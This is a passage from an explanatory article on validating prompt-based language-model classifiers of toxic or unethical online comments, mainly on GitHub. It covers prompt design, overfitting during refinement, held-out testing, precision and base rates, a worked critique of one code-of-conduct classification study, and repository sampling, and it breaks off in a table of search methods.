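# Validating prompt-based language-model classifiers of toxic or unethical online text

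## What a prompt-based classifier is and what a test score measures

A prompt-based classifier is a large language model (a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce text) that sorts comments into categories by following written instructions, called a prompt. Researchers and moderators use such classifiers to find insults, threats and other bad conduct online. Several recent studies concern GitHub, the website where many open-source software projects keep and discuss their code. Validation means checking how far to trust the classifier's labels. This is harder than writing a prompt, because a prompt that does well on the comments its author had at hand may do badly on comments from another project, platform or group of people.

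Developers train a traditional classifier on thousands of texts that people have labelled under a policy, and the classifier has to infer the policy from those labels, as OpenAI explained in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). A prompt-based classifier is given the written policy each time it judges a text, so a developer can change the rules by editing a paragraph. It may be less accurate, however. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform the two policy-reading models it was announcing.

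### The parts of a prompt

An invented prompt for judging one comment might run as follows.

> Decide whether the comment below, from a software project's discussion page, is toxic.
>
> Toxic: the comment insults, threatens or demeans a person. Not toxic: everything else, including blunt criticism of code and swearing at one's own mistakes.
>
> Example: "Did you even read the manual, genius?" Score: 85. Example: "This function is garbage and I'm sorry I wrote it." Score: 5.
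>
> Answer with one whole number from 0 (certainly not toxic) to 100 (certainly toxic) and nothing else.
>
> Comment: {comment}

The first line of the prompt states the task. The category definitions, two worked examples and the output format follow, and the software replaces the braces with the comment to classify. The decision threshold, which is not in the prompt, is the score (say 50) above which the moderator's software flags a comment.

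Published prompts combine these parts differently. The one in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists six kinds of toxic comment and requires a single digit, 0 or 1, which leaves the cut-off to the model. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) offers four answers, from "very toxic" through "hard to say" to "not toxic", and counts the two toxic answers as flags, which serves as a threshold. Dev, Sultana and Bosu (2025), in *Beyond Binary Moderation*, wrote a longer prompt to detect eleven kinds of sexist or misogynistic comment on GitHub. It also includes a role for the model (maintainer of an open-source project), guidelines for comments that fit several categories, and a request for a confidence score between 0 and 1.

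Category definitions determine what a classifier looks for, and they can draw on four related concepts. The comment-scoring service Perspective API describes toxic texts as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" (quoted in Zhuo, Yang and Peng, *Combating Toxic Language*, 2025). *The "Shut the f\*\*k up" Phenomenon* (2021), a study of code reviews, uses a definition of incivility as a needlessly disrespectful tone towards a forum, its participants or its topics. Hate speech, according to the United Nations' *Understanding hate speech*, attacks or demeans people because of who they are, for example their religion, ethnicity or gender. A breach of a code of conduct is whatever a community's written rules forbid. In open source, those rules often come from the Contributor Covenant, a template that thousands of communities have adopted, according to the Organization for Ethical Source (2025).

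A polite comment that reveals a contributor's home address can breach a code of conduct without being uncivil or hateful. Even published definitions of toxicity disagree, so a score for "toxicity detection" means little unless the reader knows the definition used. Perspective's definition will outlast the service, which will run only until 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

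### Refinement fits the prompt to data

Most authors revise their first prompt. They run it on labelled comments, look at the errors and rewrite the definitions, rules or examples, often many times. This process, called prompt refinement, can seem different from training because it doesn't change the model's weights, the internal numbers set during training.

A case from Dev and colleagues shows why a prompt's score on the comments used to revise it deserves suspicion. Human annotators had labelled a comment joking about "Karen's clients" as stereotyping, because "Karen" is a mocking name for a type of woman. With version 14 of the prompt, the comment was classified as neutral. By version 19, the researchers had widened the definition of stereotyping to include gendered tropes, added a rule for such references and inserted a similar example about "a blonde". Three models then classified the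 comment correctly. The labels had influenced the classifier because a person read its errors and revised the prompt. Across the whole refinement, the best model's Matthews correlation coefficient rose from 0.349 to 0.501 (1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing), but the researchers measured this gain on the same 1,440 comments that guided the revisions.

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, formally describe prompt optimisation as a search for the prompt with the lowest average error over a set of labelled texts, with the model held fixed. Training any classifier can be described the same way, except that the search adjusts weights instead of words. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) applies this description to both manual tuning and automated search, and warns that with little data, a prompt's score on the examples used to tune it may be a poor guide to its score on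 new ones.

Such a search can pick up rules that help only with the texts at hand. Fu and colleagues illustrate this with a counting task. The instruction "List each item before producing the final count" helps with every input, whereas a rule that tomatoes count as vegetables helps only when the input includes tomatoes. Adding many such narrow rules makes the prompt longer and raises its score on the data that produced them. If that gain does not carry over to new data, it is called prompt overfitting. The "Karen" rule falls somewhere between these extremes, and fixing the classification of one comment does not show how many others the rule would fix.

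### Development data, held-out data and the word "validation"

Development data are all the labelled texts that influenced the prompt, the threshold or the choice of model in any way. They include texts used only to pick the best of several finished prompts, as well as the examples printed in the prompt, which is why *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) kept its three examples out of the evaluation. Held-out data are labelled texts that influenced none of these choices and that the researchers score after the classifier is fixed. If the researchers then study the errors and rewrite the prompt, the held-out data become development data, and they need new held-out data to test the next version.

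How much this matters depends partly on the number of examples. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), a study of whether models can judge if claims are grounded in evidence, two prompts each got 16 of 24 development examples right, so the development score gave no basis for choosing between them. On 120 held-out examples, their scores differed by 8.34 percentage points.

Held-out data usually come from the same source as the development data. Fu and colleagues point out that a prompt may keep performing well on such data while it gets worse on related tasks elsewhere. External validation tests the classifier on data that other people collected, or that come from another time or source. The tutorial *AI and Machine Learning Terminology in Medicine, Psychology, and Social Sciences* reserves the term for a test on an independent dataset, usually from a separate group of people, region or institution.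 For a comment classifier, that might be discussions from another project, labelled by other annotators. Setting aside a random fifth of one's own dataset does not qualify, but *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy*, an appraisal of 80 studies of AI against drug-resistant infections, found that seven called a random split of one dataset "external validation" or "independent".

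The word "validation" on its own is ambiguous. In machine learning, a validation set is the part of the development data used to compare candidate versions during tuning. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) follows this usage. It searched for a better prompt on a 24-task validation set and reported its headline result on a separate test set of 500 tasks. Software-engineering papers often use "validation" to mean the final test instead. In *Ethical Classification of Non-Coding Contributions in Open-Source Projects via Large Language Models*, Cobos and Cánovas Izquierdo (2025) refined their prompt on 50 and then 500 GitHub comments, then tested it on 2,024 others, which they call the "validation dataset".

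A paper's field doesn't reliably show what it means by "validation" either. Anindya, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Toxicity Filtering for Open-Source Code Reviews*, also write for software engineers, but they scored their prompt on their "validation set" at each of five stages of rewriting. In medical imaging, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2020), in *Inconsistency in the use of the term "validation"*, read 201 papers and found that 118 used the word for tuning alone, 74 for testing alone and 9 for both. A reader needs to establish whether anyone changed the prompt, the threshold or the model after seeing results on the set. If someone did, the set is development data, whatever the paper calls it.

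### From four counts to a score

Suppose the classifier uses the prompt above, with its threshold fixed, to classify 200 held-out comments. Human annotators labeled 100 of them toxic and 100 harmless. A confusion table compares the classifier's decisions with the annotators' labels. The numbers, like the prompt, are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 80 | 20 | 100 |
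| Harmless | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Total | 85 | 115 | 200 |

Recall is the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags, here 80 of 100, or 0.80. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless comments that it wrongly flags, here 5 of 100, or 0.05. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are toxic, here 80 of 85, or 0.94. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.94 × 0.80 / (0.94 + 0.80), or about 0.86. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a classifier with perfect precision and a recall of 0.10 has an F1 of only 0.18.

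All four figures apply only to the threshold at which they were calculated. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) applies several thresholds to the same scores on a constructed test set of 2,000 cases. Lowering the threshold from 0.568 to 0.280 raised recall from 0.78 to 0.95 and reduced precision from 0.70 to 0.35.

F1 also leaves out true negatives, the harmless comments that the classifier correctly labels harmless (95 in the table). The Matthews correlation coefficient uses all four cells. It measures the correlation between the true labels and the classifier's labels, and is 1 if they always match, 0 if the classifier does no better than chance, and −1 if it is always wrong. In another constructed example, Baygin and colleagues raised the number of true negatives from 0 to 10,000 and held the other three cells fixed. F1 stayed at 0.90, while the Matthews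 coefficient rose from −0.10 to 0.90.

Cohen's kappa measures how much two sets of labels agree beyond chance, given how often each labeller uses each label. Researchers mostly use it to compare two human annotators, but it can also compare a classifier with a human. Chance agreement is high when nearly everything falls into one category, so the same raw agreement can give very different kappas. Baygin and colleagues show two tables with 85% agreement each, where kappa is 0.70 for the balanced table and 0.32 for the lopsided one. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) finds that kappa is one of only two measures it compares that correct fully for chance, but that an additional error can sometimes raise either of them.

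### Precision depends on the base rate

Half of the 200 invented comments were toxic. On most real sites the share is far smaller, and precision changes with that share even if the classifier's recall and false-positive rate stay the same. Let *b* be the base rate, which is the share of all comments that are truly toxic, *r* the recall, *f* the false-positive rate, and *N* the number of comments the classifier judges.

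Of these, *N* × *b* are toxic, and the classifier flags a share *r* of them, which makes *N* × *b* × *r* correct flags. The remaining *N* × (1 − *b*) comments are harmless, and it flags a share *f* of those, which makes *N* × (1 − *b*) × *f* false alarms. Precision is the number of correct flags divided by the number of all flags. *N* cancels, leaving

**precision = *b* × *r* / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)**

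With *b* = 0.5, *r* = 0.80 and *f* = 0.05, the formula gives a precision of 0.40 / 0.425 = 0.94, which matches the confusion table. Substituting this precision into the harmonic mean of precision and recall gives F1, as in *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021). The next table uses the same classifier and the same 100 toxic comments but adds more harmless ones.

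| Base rate | Harmless comments | False alarms | Recall | Precision | F1 | Matthews | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 900 | 45 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 1% | 9,900 | 495 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.22 |

In the last row, the classifier still flags 80 of the 100 toxic comments, but it also flags 5% of the 9,900 harmless ones, which is 495. A moderator who reviews the flagged comments will find about six harmless ones for every toxic one.

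The arithmetic is easier with odds. This classifier is 16 times as likely to flag a toxic comment as a harmless one (0.80 / 0.05), so a flag multiplies the odds of toxicity by 16. Even odds become 16 to 1, while odds of 1 to 99 become 16 to 99, which means the flagged comment is still much more likely to be harmless than toxic.

The Matthews coefficient and kappa also fall, so their correction for chance does not make them comparable between test sets with different shares of toxic text. With recall at 0.80 and the false-positive rate at 0.10, Baygin and colleagues found that precision fell from 0.889 to 0.008 and F1 from 0.842 to 0.016 as the share of toxic text fell from one half to one in a thousand. A classifier with a published F1 of 0.84 could therefore be nearly useless on a site where toxic comments are that rare, and readers cannot tell whether it is if the paper does not report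 the make-up of its test set.

Recall and the false-positive rate do not depend on the base rate, as *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) notes, so they are the figures to use when applying test results to a new site. But the formula holds only if nothing except the base rate has changed. If people on the new site insult each other more subtly, recall will drop, and measuring the drop requires labelled comments from that site.

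## A complete example: a conduct prompt tested on 2,024 open-source comments

The numbers in the confusion table above are invented, but Cobos and Cánovas Izquierdo published real precision and recall figures for each of the ten categories in their GitHub prompt. These are enough to rebuild part of their confusion table and check several of their conclusions. They classified "non-coding contributions", meaning issues (bug reports and proposals for changes) and the comments people post under them.

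### Ten flags from a code of conduct

The categories come from Cobos and Cánovas Izquierdo (2025), whose paper *A Bot-based Approach to Manage Codes of Conduct in Open-Source Projects* is about bots that help projects adopt and enforce a code of conduct. The researchers found such codes in 19.32% of 12,000 popular code repositories, and 82.85% of the codes referred to the Contributor Covenant. They then turned each standard of behaviour in version 2.1 of the Covenant into a label called an ethical flag, with five flags for conduct it encourages and five for conduct it forbids.

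The classification study keeps all five positive flags: empathy and kindness, respect for differences, constructive feedback, responsibility and apology, and the common good. It keeps four of the negative flags: sexualised language, insulting or derogatory comments, public harassment, and publishing private information. A thank-you counts as empathy, and a comment about "watching over every line of code you write" counts as harassment. A tenth flag, "no flag", covers neutral comments such as a request for a code sample. A comment can carry several flags, but they must all come from one group (positive, negative or neutral), so a comment that thanks a maintainer and then insults them can be flagged as positive or negative but not both.

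Cobos and Cánovas Izquierdo left out the fifth negative flag, "inappropriate conduct", because communities differ so much on what is unprofessional. This makes the task easier, but it also removes a good deal of real misconduct. In an earlier hand search of one project for the bot paper, they found 28 violations, of which 17 were insults, 11 were inappropriate conduct and none were of the other three kinds.

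The flags are also based on one version of the Covenant. The Organization for Ethical Source released version 3.0, a major rewrite, on 28 July 2025, a day before the study appeared online. A project that adopts version 3.0 may need new definitions in the prompt, and the published scores would not apply to the changed prompt.

### Refinement on 50 comments, then 500

The classifier runs on the July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. For the first round of refinement, Cobos and Cánovas Izquierdo gathered 50 comments from GitHub, five for each flag. They revised the prompt until its overall precision reached 0.801, just above their target of 0.80. During these revisions, they told the model to assign the empathy flag whenever someone expressed thanks and the apology flag whenever someone admitted a fault. Asking for a rationale and output in JSON, a structured data format, helped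 the model recognise constructive and neutral comments.

The second round used 500 comments, 50 for each flag. The researchers added abbreviations such as "thx" to the definition of empathy, and widened constructive feedback to include error descriptions, useful links and configuration advice. The model had been confusing harassment with insults, so they gave harassment its own criterion of excessive insistence, pressure or disregard for another person's boundaries. They also made the three groups of flags mutually exclusive. They stopped at a precision of 0.874, which they considered good enough for a larger test. The final prompt has 72 lines.

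Precision was the only score they reported for either round. That is a risky stopping rule, because precision takes no account of missed cases.

The development data are also puzzling. To have 50 comments for each flag, the researchers needed 200 for the four negative flags alone. They say they collected all 500 comments randomly from GitHub and then checked them by hand, but they do not explain how a random collection included so many threats and privacy breaches when they later found hardly any for the test set.

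### Real comments, synthetic violations

For the test, Cobos and Cánovas Izquierdo considered only active public projects with more than 1,000 issues, at least 300 of them open, and a code change in the previous seven days. From these they randomly chose kohya_ss, a tool for training image-generation models, and react-spectrum, Adobe's library of interface components. On 5 January 2025 they collected the issues and comments and sampled 1,000 from each project.

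Two annotators labelled the 2,000 comments independently, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.79. They found too few violations to measure how well the classifier detects them. The researchers therefore created 250 synthetic comments: 100 insults and 50 each of sexualised language, harassment and published private information. They generated drafts with an "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama 3, modified to comply with offensive requests, and edited them by hand to fit the intended flag. The same two annotators then reviewed the synthetic comments, with a kappa of 0.94.

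This made 2,250 comments. The researchers kept only the 2,024 on which the annotators fully agreed and dropped the rest, about one in ten.

### Results by flag

| Flag | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy and kindness | 0.906 | 0.874 | 0.890 |
| Respect for differences | 0.811 | 0.833 | 0.822 |
| Constructive feedback | 0.982 | 0.803 | 0.884 |
| Responsibility and apology | 0.977 | 0.905 | 0.940 |
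| Common good | 0.764 | 0.917 | 0.833 |
| Sexualised language | 0.791 | 0.791 | 0.791 |
| Insulting comments | 0.853 | 0.865 | 0.859 |
| Public harassment | 0.886 | 0.689 | 0.775 |
| Private information | 1.000 | 0.771 | 0.871 |
| No flag | 0.737 | 0.981 | 0.842 |

The classifier did best on apologies, which usually contain an explicit "sorry". It was weakest in areas that the second round of refinement was meant to improve. More than a quarter of the comments it labelled neutral should have had another label, and Cobos and Cánovas Izquierdo noticed that many of these contained a link or a testing suggestion, which the widened definition of constructive feedback was meant to cover. Harassment had the lowest recall of all ten flags despite its new criterion. The earlier prompts were not tested on the same comments, so we can't tell whether the rewrites failed or the scores would have been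 even lower without them.

The classifier got the whole set of flags right for 81.12% of the comments.

The counts behind the four negative flags can be reconstructed from their published precision and recall. For harassment, a recall of 0.6889 is consistent with catching 31 of 45 true cases, and a precision of 0.8857 with 31 of 35 flags being correct. The counts reconstructed this way for all four flags also reproduce the published pooled precision and recall.

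| Flag | True cases | Found | Missed | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised language | 43 | 34 | 9 | 9 |
| Insulting comments | 148 | 128 | 20 | 22 |
| Public harassment | 45 | 31 | 14 | 4 |
| Private information | 35 | 27 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 271 | 220 | 51 | 35 |

These numbers are small. Finding 31 of 45 harassment cases gives a 95% confidence interval for recall of about 54% to 80%. This interval accounts only for sampling error, not for the fact that most or all of the cases are synthetic.

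The last column matters more to a moderator. Some of the 35 wrong flags may confuse two kinds of violation, such as an insult flag on a harassing comment, and these would do little harm. Others may be on harmless comments. At least 1,753 of the 2,024 comments were harmless, so the false-positive rate is between zero and 2%. Precision varies widely within that range. If one comment in a hundred is a violation and the classifier finds 81% of them, the formula from the previous section gives a precision of 0.89 at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but only 0.29 at 2%. The published results do not show which of these rates is closer to the actual one.

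### A discrepancy in the group precision

Cobos and Cánovas Izquierdo also summarise the results by group, using micro and macro averages. A micro average pools all the individual flags before calculating the score, so common flags count for more. A macro average calculates a score for each flag and then weights them equally.

| Flags | Micro precision | Macro precision | Micro recall | Macro recall |
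|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and neutral (6) | 0.8846 | 0.8841 | 0.8688 | 0.8857 |
| Negative (4) | 0.8627 | 0.8824 | 0.8118 | 0.7790 |
| Overall (10) | 0.8682 | 0.8706 | 0.8625 | 0.8430 |

The precision columns are inconsistent. Overall macro precision must lie between the values for the two groups. Six flags averaging 0.8841 and four averaging 0.8824 give 0.883, but the published overall figure is 0.8706, which is below both. The overall micro precision of 0.8682 does lie between its two group values, but it is so close to the negative one that about three quarters of the flags the classifier assigned would have to be negative. It assigned only 255 negative flags to 2,024 comments, according to the reconstructed counts. With realistic weights, the group figures imply an overall micro precision of about 0.88.

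The mismatch seems to come from the published precision for the positive and neutral flags, which is about 0.02 too high. The individual precisions for those six flags average 0.863, not 0.884. The overall row seems right, since the precisions for all ten flags average exactly the published 0.8706. The four negative flags average 0.882, also as published, and all the recall figures agree. The F1 scores for the positive and neutral group are probably too high as well, because they depend on precision.

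One possible cause is that the researchers calculated this row only on comments whose true flags were positive or neutral. That would exclude violations the classifier labelled as harmless, raising precision without changing recall. However, they do not describe doing this, and a simple slip is just as possible. Their published replication package includes the classifier, the dataset and the results, so anyone can recount the row.

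The correction is small and does not change the headline result, but it does change one comparison. The classifier's macro-averaged precision was slightly higher on negative flags than on the others (0.882 against 0.863), and its weakness on violations is that it misses them.

### Three runs and five more projects

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so Cobos and Cánovas Izquierdo ran the classifier three times on the test set. All three runs produced an identical set of flags for 86.33% of the comments, and at least one flag stayed the same for 94.10%, which they call high stability. About 280 comments therefore received a different set of flags in at least one run, and about 120 had no flag in common across the three. The researchers do not report how much precision and recall varied between runs, which readers would need to judge differences of a point or two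 between scores. They also do not report stability separately for violations and other flags. That matters because a harassing comment flagged in only two of three runs is a bigger problem than a thank-you that is only sometimes also flagged as constructive.

They then applied the classifier to 7,862 contributions posted in five other GitHub projects during 2024. The percentages for each project add up to about 100, so they are shares of all flags assigned, not of comments.

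| Project | Empathy | Constructive feedback | Insults | No flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 24.4% | 33.9% | 0.2% | 28.4% |
| PowerShell | 7.5% | 43.7% | 2.2% | 24.5% |
| Playwright | 11.9% | 49.0% | 0.7% | 22.8% |
| Immich | 8.5% | 41.6% | 0.4% | 37.8% |
| Dify | 21.8% | 39.2% | 0.6% | 18.5% |

The researchers take these figures to describe the communities themselves. They suggest, for instance, that PowerShell's low share of empathy may reflect formal governance by Microsoft and a very technical group of contributors. That may be true, but the researchers report no human labels for these comments, so the case study shows how someone might use the classifier without testing it. PowerShell's insult share is eleven times that of Files. This could be because its contributors insult each other more, or because they criticise code more bluntly and set off more false alarms. The five projects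 together have at most a couple of hundred or so negative flags, so one person could read every flagged comment in an afternoon to find out.

### How independent was the test?

Cobos and Cánovas Izquierdo describe their test set as "entirely distinct and independent" of the data used for refinement. They say the two projects represent diverse kinds of interaction, which should reduce the risk of a prompt that works in only one domain. Because they tested the classifier on non-coding contributions to open-source projects, they warn against generalising the results to other kinds of text.

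The first claim holds in the most important sense. The researchers report no change to the prompt after the test, so the 2,024 comments count as held-out data by the definition in the previous section. Precision hardly changed, from 0.874 on the second development set to about 0.87 on the test, which is some evidence against severe prompt overfitting. This evidence is weaker than it looks because precision depends on the mix of cases. The development set had equal numbers of each flag and the test set did not, so an easier mix could hide a real loss of accuracy. The two development scores are not comparable with each other either, because they come from different sets of comments. Running the first, intermediate and final prompts on the same test set would have shown more clearly whether the gains held up.

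One of the two test projects, kohya_ss, was also familiar to the researchers. In the bot paper, Cobos and Cánovas Izquierdo had already searched all of it by hand for examples of each flag. They tried an earlier prompt on what they found, using another model, Mixtral-8x22B. It detected on average only 43.60% of the positive flags, and they concluded that a usable tool would need more careful prompt engineering. Errors on kohya_ss comments were therefore among the reasons for writing a better prompt, and some of those comments may have reappeared in the random sample of 1,000. A project the researchers had never studied would have made a stronger test, though none of this suggests that they tuned the new prompt to kohya_ss. If the scores were split by project, the results for the other project, react-spectrum, could serve as a partial check.

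Both projects are on GitHub, where people discuss software in a similar style under similar rules. Even so, a classifier can perform worse on a new GitHub project. *Mining Ethical Concerns from Open-Source Project Repositories* (Li, 2026) tested a traditional classifier, trained on 3,084 labelled comments, on a project absent from the training data. The classifier's macro F1 for spotting ethical concerns was 0.75, compared with 0.68 in cross-validation (repeated tests on held-back parts of the training data). Its score for sorting those concerns into themes fell from 0.79 to 0.53, although on a restricted set of themes. A single overall score from two new projects could hide a similar difference between easy and hard categories.

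The synthetic violations are the most serious weakness. The researchers edited each one until it clearly fitted the definition of its flag, and the prompt contains definitions of the same flags. The test of the negative class is therefore close to a test of whether the model can match a definition to a text written to illustrate it. Real harassment is often harder to recognise, since it may consist of ten polite but unwelcome messages. The annotators also agreed more on the synthetic comments (kappa 0.94) than on the real ones (0.79), which suggests that the synthetic comments were easier to classify, although part of the gap may be due to the annotators knowing that every synthetic comment was supposed to be a violation.

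There is also some direct evidence that scores on generated text can overstate how well a prompt works. The Mixtral prompt that Cobos and Cánovas Izquierdo tried on kohya_ss had earlier identified the right flag in 84.02% of 1,100 comments, almost all of them unedited ChatGPT output. On the real comments from kohya_ss, it found two thirds of the insults and fewer than half of the positive flags. The two tests used different measures and the second was small, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, the drop is a reason to treat the 0.81 recall on violations as closer to an upper limit than to an estimate for real projects.

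Removing the disputed comments probably raised the scores as well, since texts on which two people disagree tend to be hard for a classifier. The classifier got every flag right on 81.12% of the 2,024 comments, or about 1,642. In the worst case, it would have failed on all 226 disputed comments, and the figure for the full 2,250 would be 73%. The true effect is likely smaller, but a moderator has to judge disputed comments too.

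Cobos and Cánovas Izquierdo defend their use of synthetic violations by arguing that real ones are rare everywhere on GitHub. To check this, they ran their classifier on another 20,000 random contributions and found a similar distribution of flags. This check is circular, because a classifier that missed most subtle insults would report few insults in any sample, however many there were. The hand-labelling of the 2,000 real comments is better evidence, since two people read them all and found very few violations, but it covers only two projects. Having people read a random few hundred of the 20,000 comments, especially ones without a negative flag, would have tested the claim properly. It would still have missed comments that moderators had already deleted, and the researchers suggest such deletions as a reason violations are scarce.

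### What the design establishes and leaves untested

The study supports these conclusions:

- With its prompt fixed, the classifier can label ordinary comments from two active GitHub projects with precision and recall of about 0.87 on the positive and neutral flags, where two annotators agree on the answer.
- It recognises most violations that people have written or edited to be clear examples, but misses nearly a third of the harassment.
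- About one comment in seven gets a different set of flags when the classifier runs three times.

It leaves these questions open:

- How many real violations does the classifier find? Answering this takes misconduct that contributors actually wrote, perhaps from archived discussions or reports to moderators, two sources the researchers propose for future work.
- How many harmless comments does it flag as violations?
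- Did the refinement help on new data, and would a short prompt or another model have done as well?
- How does it treat comments on which careful readers disagree?
- Does it work on discussions of proposed code changes, on languages other than English, or on sites other than GitHub?

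## Choosing the repositories, platforms and comments for the test

The test comments in the conduct study came from two GitHub projects and a text generator, so its scores are weak evidence of how well the prompt would work on the rest of GitHub. Labelling more comments from the same two projects would hardly have helped. Researchers have to choose their sources before labelling starts, and that choice limits what any score can show.

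### The target population

The target population is all the comments that a claim about the classifier is meant to cover. Its description needs to include at least the platform, kind of message, language and period, as in "English comments on issues in public GitHub projects, posted in 2026".

The kind of message matters even within one platform. In *How heated is it?*, Ferreira, Adams and Cheng (2022) found tones in GitHub issues that had not appeared in Linux kernel code reviews, such as protest at a maintainer's heavy-handedness. They suggest that people mostly discuss problems in issues and solutions in code reviews, and that the communities also differ in style. A test on issues alone therefore gives weak support to a claim about code reviews. It gives no support to a claim about other languages, since most researchers who collect GitHub discussions drop non-English threads.

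The description should also specify whether the test covers comments as originally posted or only those left after moderation. A tool that hides insults as they arrive has to judge comments that may be gone when a researcher downloads the thread a year later. Ferreira and colleagues could not read hidden or deleted comments, and they warn that some threads they coded as civil may have contained insults that a maintainer had removed. Collecting comments soon after they appear reduces this loss. GitHub Archive, described in *Towards Understanding the Open Source Interest in Gender-Related GitHub Projects* (2023), saves public activity every hour.

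### Filters narrow the claim

A researcher draws the sample from a sampling frame, a list that should match the target population. GitHub offers no convenient list of all its projects, and *Modeling Sampling Workflows for Code Repositories* (2026) notes that this makes random sampling hard. It recommends Software Heritage, an archive of source code from several hosting sites, as a wider frame for open source. The archive would supply a list of projects, but the researcher would still have to collect the comments from each site.

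One workaround is to draw random repository numbers and ask GitHub for the public repositories that follow them, as in *Floating-Point Usage on GitHub* (2025). Most of the repositories this finds are useless for testing a comment classifier. According to Kalliamvakou and colleagues' list of the perils of mining GitHub, reproduced in *Are Game Engines Software Frameworks?* (2020), 71.6% of repositories are personal and most are inactive. The tool Reaper, which looks for signs of organised software development, accepted only 24.07% of 1,857,423 projects. Researchers therefore filter the repositories, and each filter narrows the set of repositories to which their results apply.

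Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026), in *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, combined several common filters to select 340 repositories. Each had at least 1,000 stars (bookmarks users give to projects they like), at least 100 issues, a recent code change, and either a locked conversation or a code of conduct. They acknowledge that they may have missed patterns of toxicity in smaller or less active projects.

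A cut-off of 1,000 stars would have removed well over half the projects sampled in *What's Inside a GitHub Repository?* (2026). That study required only 100 stars and some activity, and its median project had 211 stars. Stars are also a poor measure of a project's quality, because ranking by them may reward active marketing (*Teaching Mining Software Repositories*, 2025). Popular projects attract strangers, and this affects how much toxicity a sample contains and of what kind. In *Understanding and Predicting Derailment in Toxic Conversations on GitHub* (2025), Imran, Zita and colleagues found that people from outside the project had opened 76% of toxic conversations and 52% of the others. A sample of popular projects therefore probably contains more demands from frustrated users, and fewer quarrels between two developers who know each other, than GitHub as a whole.

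A code-of-conduct filter selects projects whose maintainers have thought about moderation. The conduct study's team had earlier found a code in only about a fifth of 12,000 popular repositories, so requiring one would exclude about four fifths even among popular projects. Rahman and colleagues' rule is looser because a locked conversation also qualifies a project, but it still leaves out projects with neither rules nor visible moderation. People may behave worse in those projects, and a test on the remaining ones cannot show whether the classifier would detect that behavior.

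Requiring at least one thread locked as "too heated" is stricter still. Ferreira and colleagues checked 3,931 projects from Apple, Google and Microsoft and found such a thread in 50. That filter suited a study of locking, but a test set built with it would represent about 1% of those companies' projects.

A large sample can still cover only a narrow range of projects. Win, Wang and Tan (2023), in *Automatic Detecting Unethical Behavior in Open-source Software Projects*, built Etor, a rule-based tool that looks for six kinds of misconduct, such as copying code without credit. To test it on recent, popular projects, they took the 1,000 most-starred and the 1,000 most-forked repositories created in 2021 (a fork is a copy that someone makes to change the code). After removing duplicates, they had 1,765 repositories with 195,621 issues and pull requests (proposed code changes). The sample contains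 no project that was several years old, with tired maintainers and long-standing feuds, and almost no obscure ones. Etor correctly reported a missing licence in 424 of the 1,765 repositories, or 24%, but that rate applies only to young, popular projects.

The Etor test also left recall unknown, and adding more repositories would not have fixed this. Two raters inspected the 703 cases that the tool flagged and confirmed 548, but nobody read a sample of the unflagged cases. The test therefore measured only precision, which Win and colleagues call the "true positive rate". Etor also does not try to detect offensive language, so its test data would need new labels before they could be used to test a toxicity prompt.

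### Drawing from the frame

Some advice from the literature on sampling repositories also applies to comments. After filtering, a random draw is better than taking the top of the list. *What's Inside a GitHub Repository?* picked 10,000 of its 116,013 eligible projects at random to avoid studying only the most popular. *On the Creation of Representative Samples of Software Repositories* (2024) reports that few studies sample at random. It adds that a sample is representative with respect to particular variables, which should be the ones that matter to the study.

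For toxicity, those variables probably include size, ownership and moderation. In *Stress and Burnout in Open Source*, Raman, Cao and colleagues (2020) used a trained classifier to compare 50 projects with many corporate contributors and 50 popular projects without a corporate link. The classifier flagged a much smaller share of issues in the corporate projects. A sample of mostly corporate projects could thus give a misleading picture of volunteer ones.

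Stratified sampling deals with this by dividing the frame into groups and drawing from each. *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) shows why it can be necessary. In its population of 116,211 repositories, a simple random sample of 3,000 would have included about 2,421 with no stars and only 95 with ten or more. The researchers instead drew 1,000 from each band of star counts. To estimate a figure for the whole population, they have to weight each band by its share of that population.

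A researcher can also sample comments by date, without first choosing projects. To study trends, Raman and colleagues took every issue in a GitHub archive from the second Monday of each month between 2012 and 2018, for a total of 1,732,124. A random sample from such a collection represents projects in proportion to how much discussion they contain. This is the mix a site-wide moderator would face, but a few busy projects may dominate it.

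### Finding toxic comments when they are rare

A random sample contains very few toxic comments. Miller, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Did You Miss My Comment or What?*, estimated that at least 1.3 in 1,000 GitHub comments are toxic. At that rate, 2,000 random comments would include two or three toxic ones, and a researcher who wanted 100 would have to read about 77,000. Raman and colleagues labelled 300 random threads and found none that were toxic.

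Researchers search where toxic comments are likely to be. Miller and colleagues compared five search methods by labelling some of the threads each one found.

| Search method | Threads labelled | Toxic | Share toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity detector, applied to the opening post | 494 | 82 | 17% |
| Toxicity detector, applied to later comments | 225 | 69 | 31% |
| The phrase "code of conduct" | 179 | 33 | 18% |
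| Locked as "too heated" | 165 | 40 | 24% |
| Deleted issues recovered from an archive | 1,644 | 29 | 2% |

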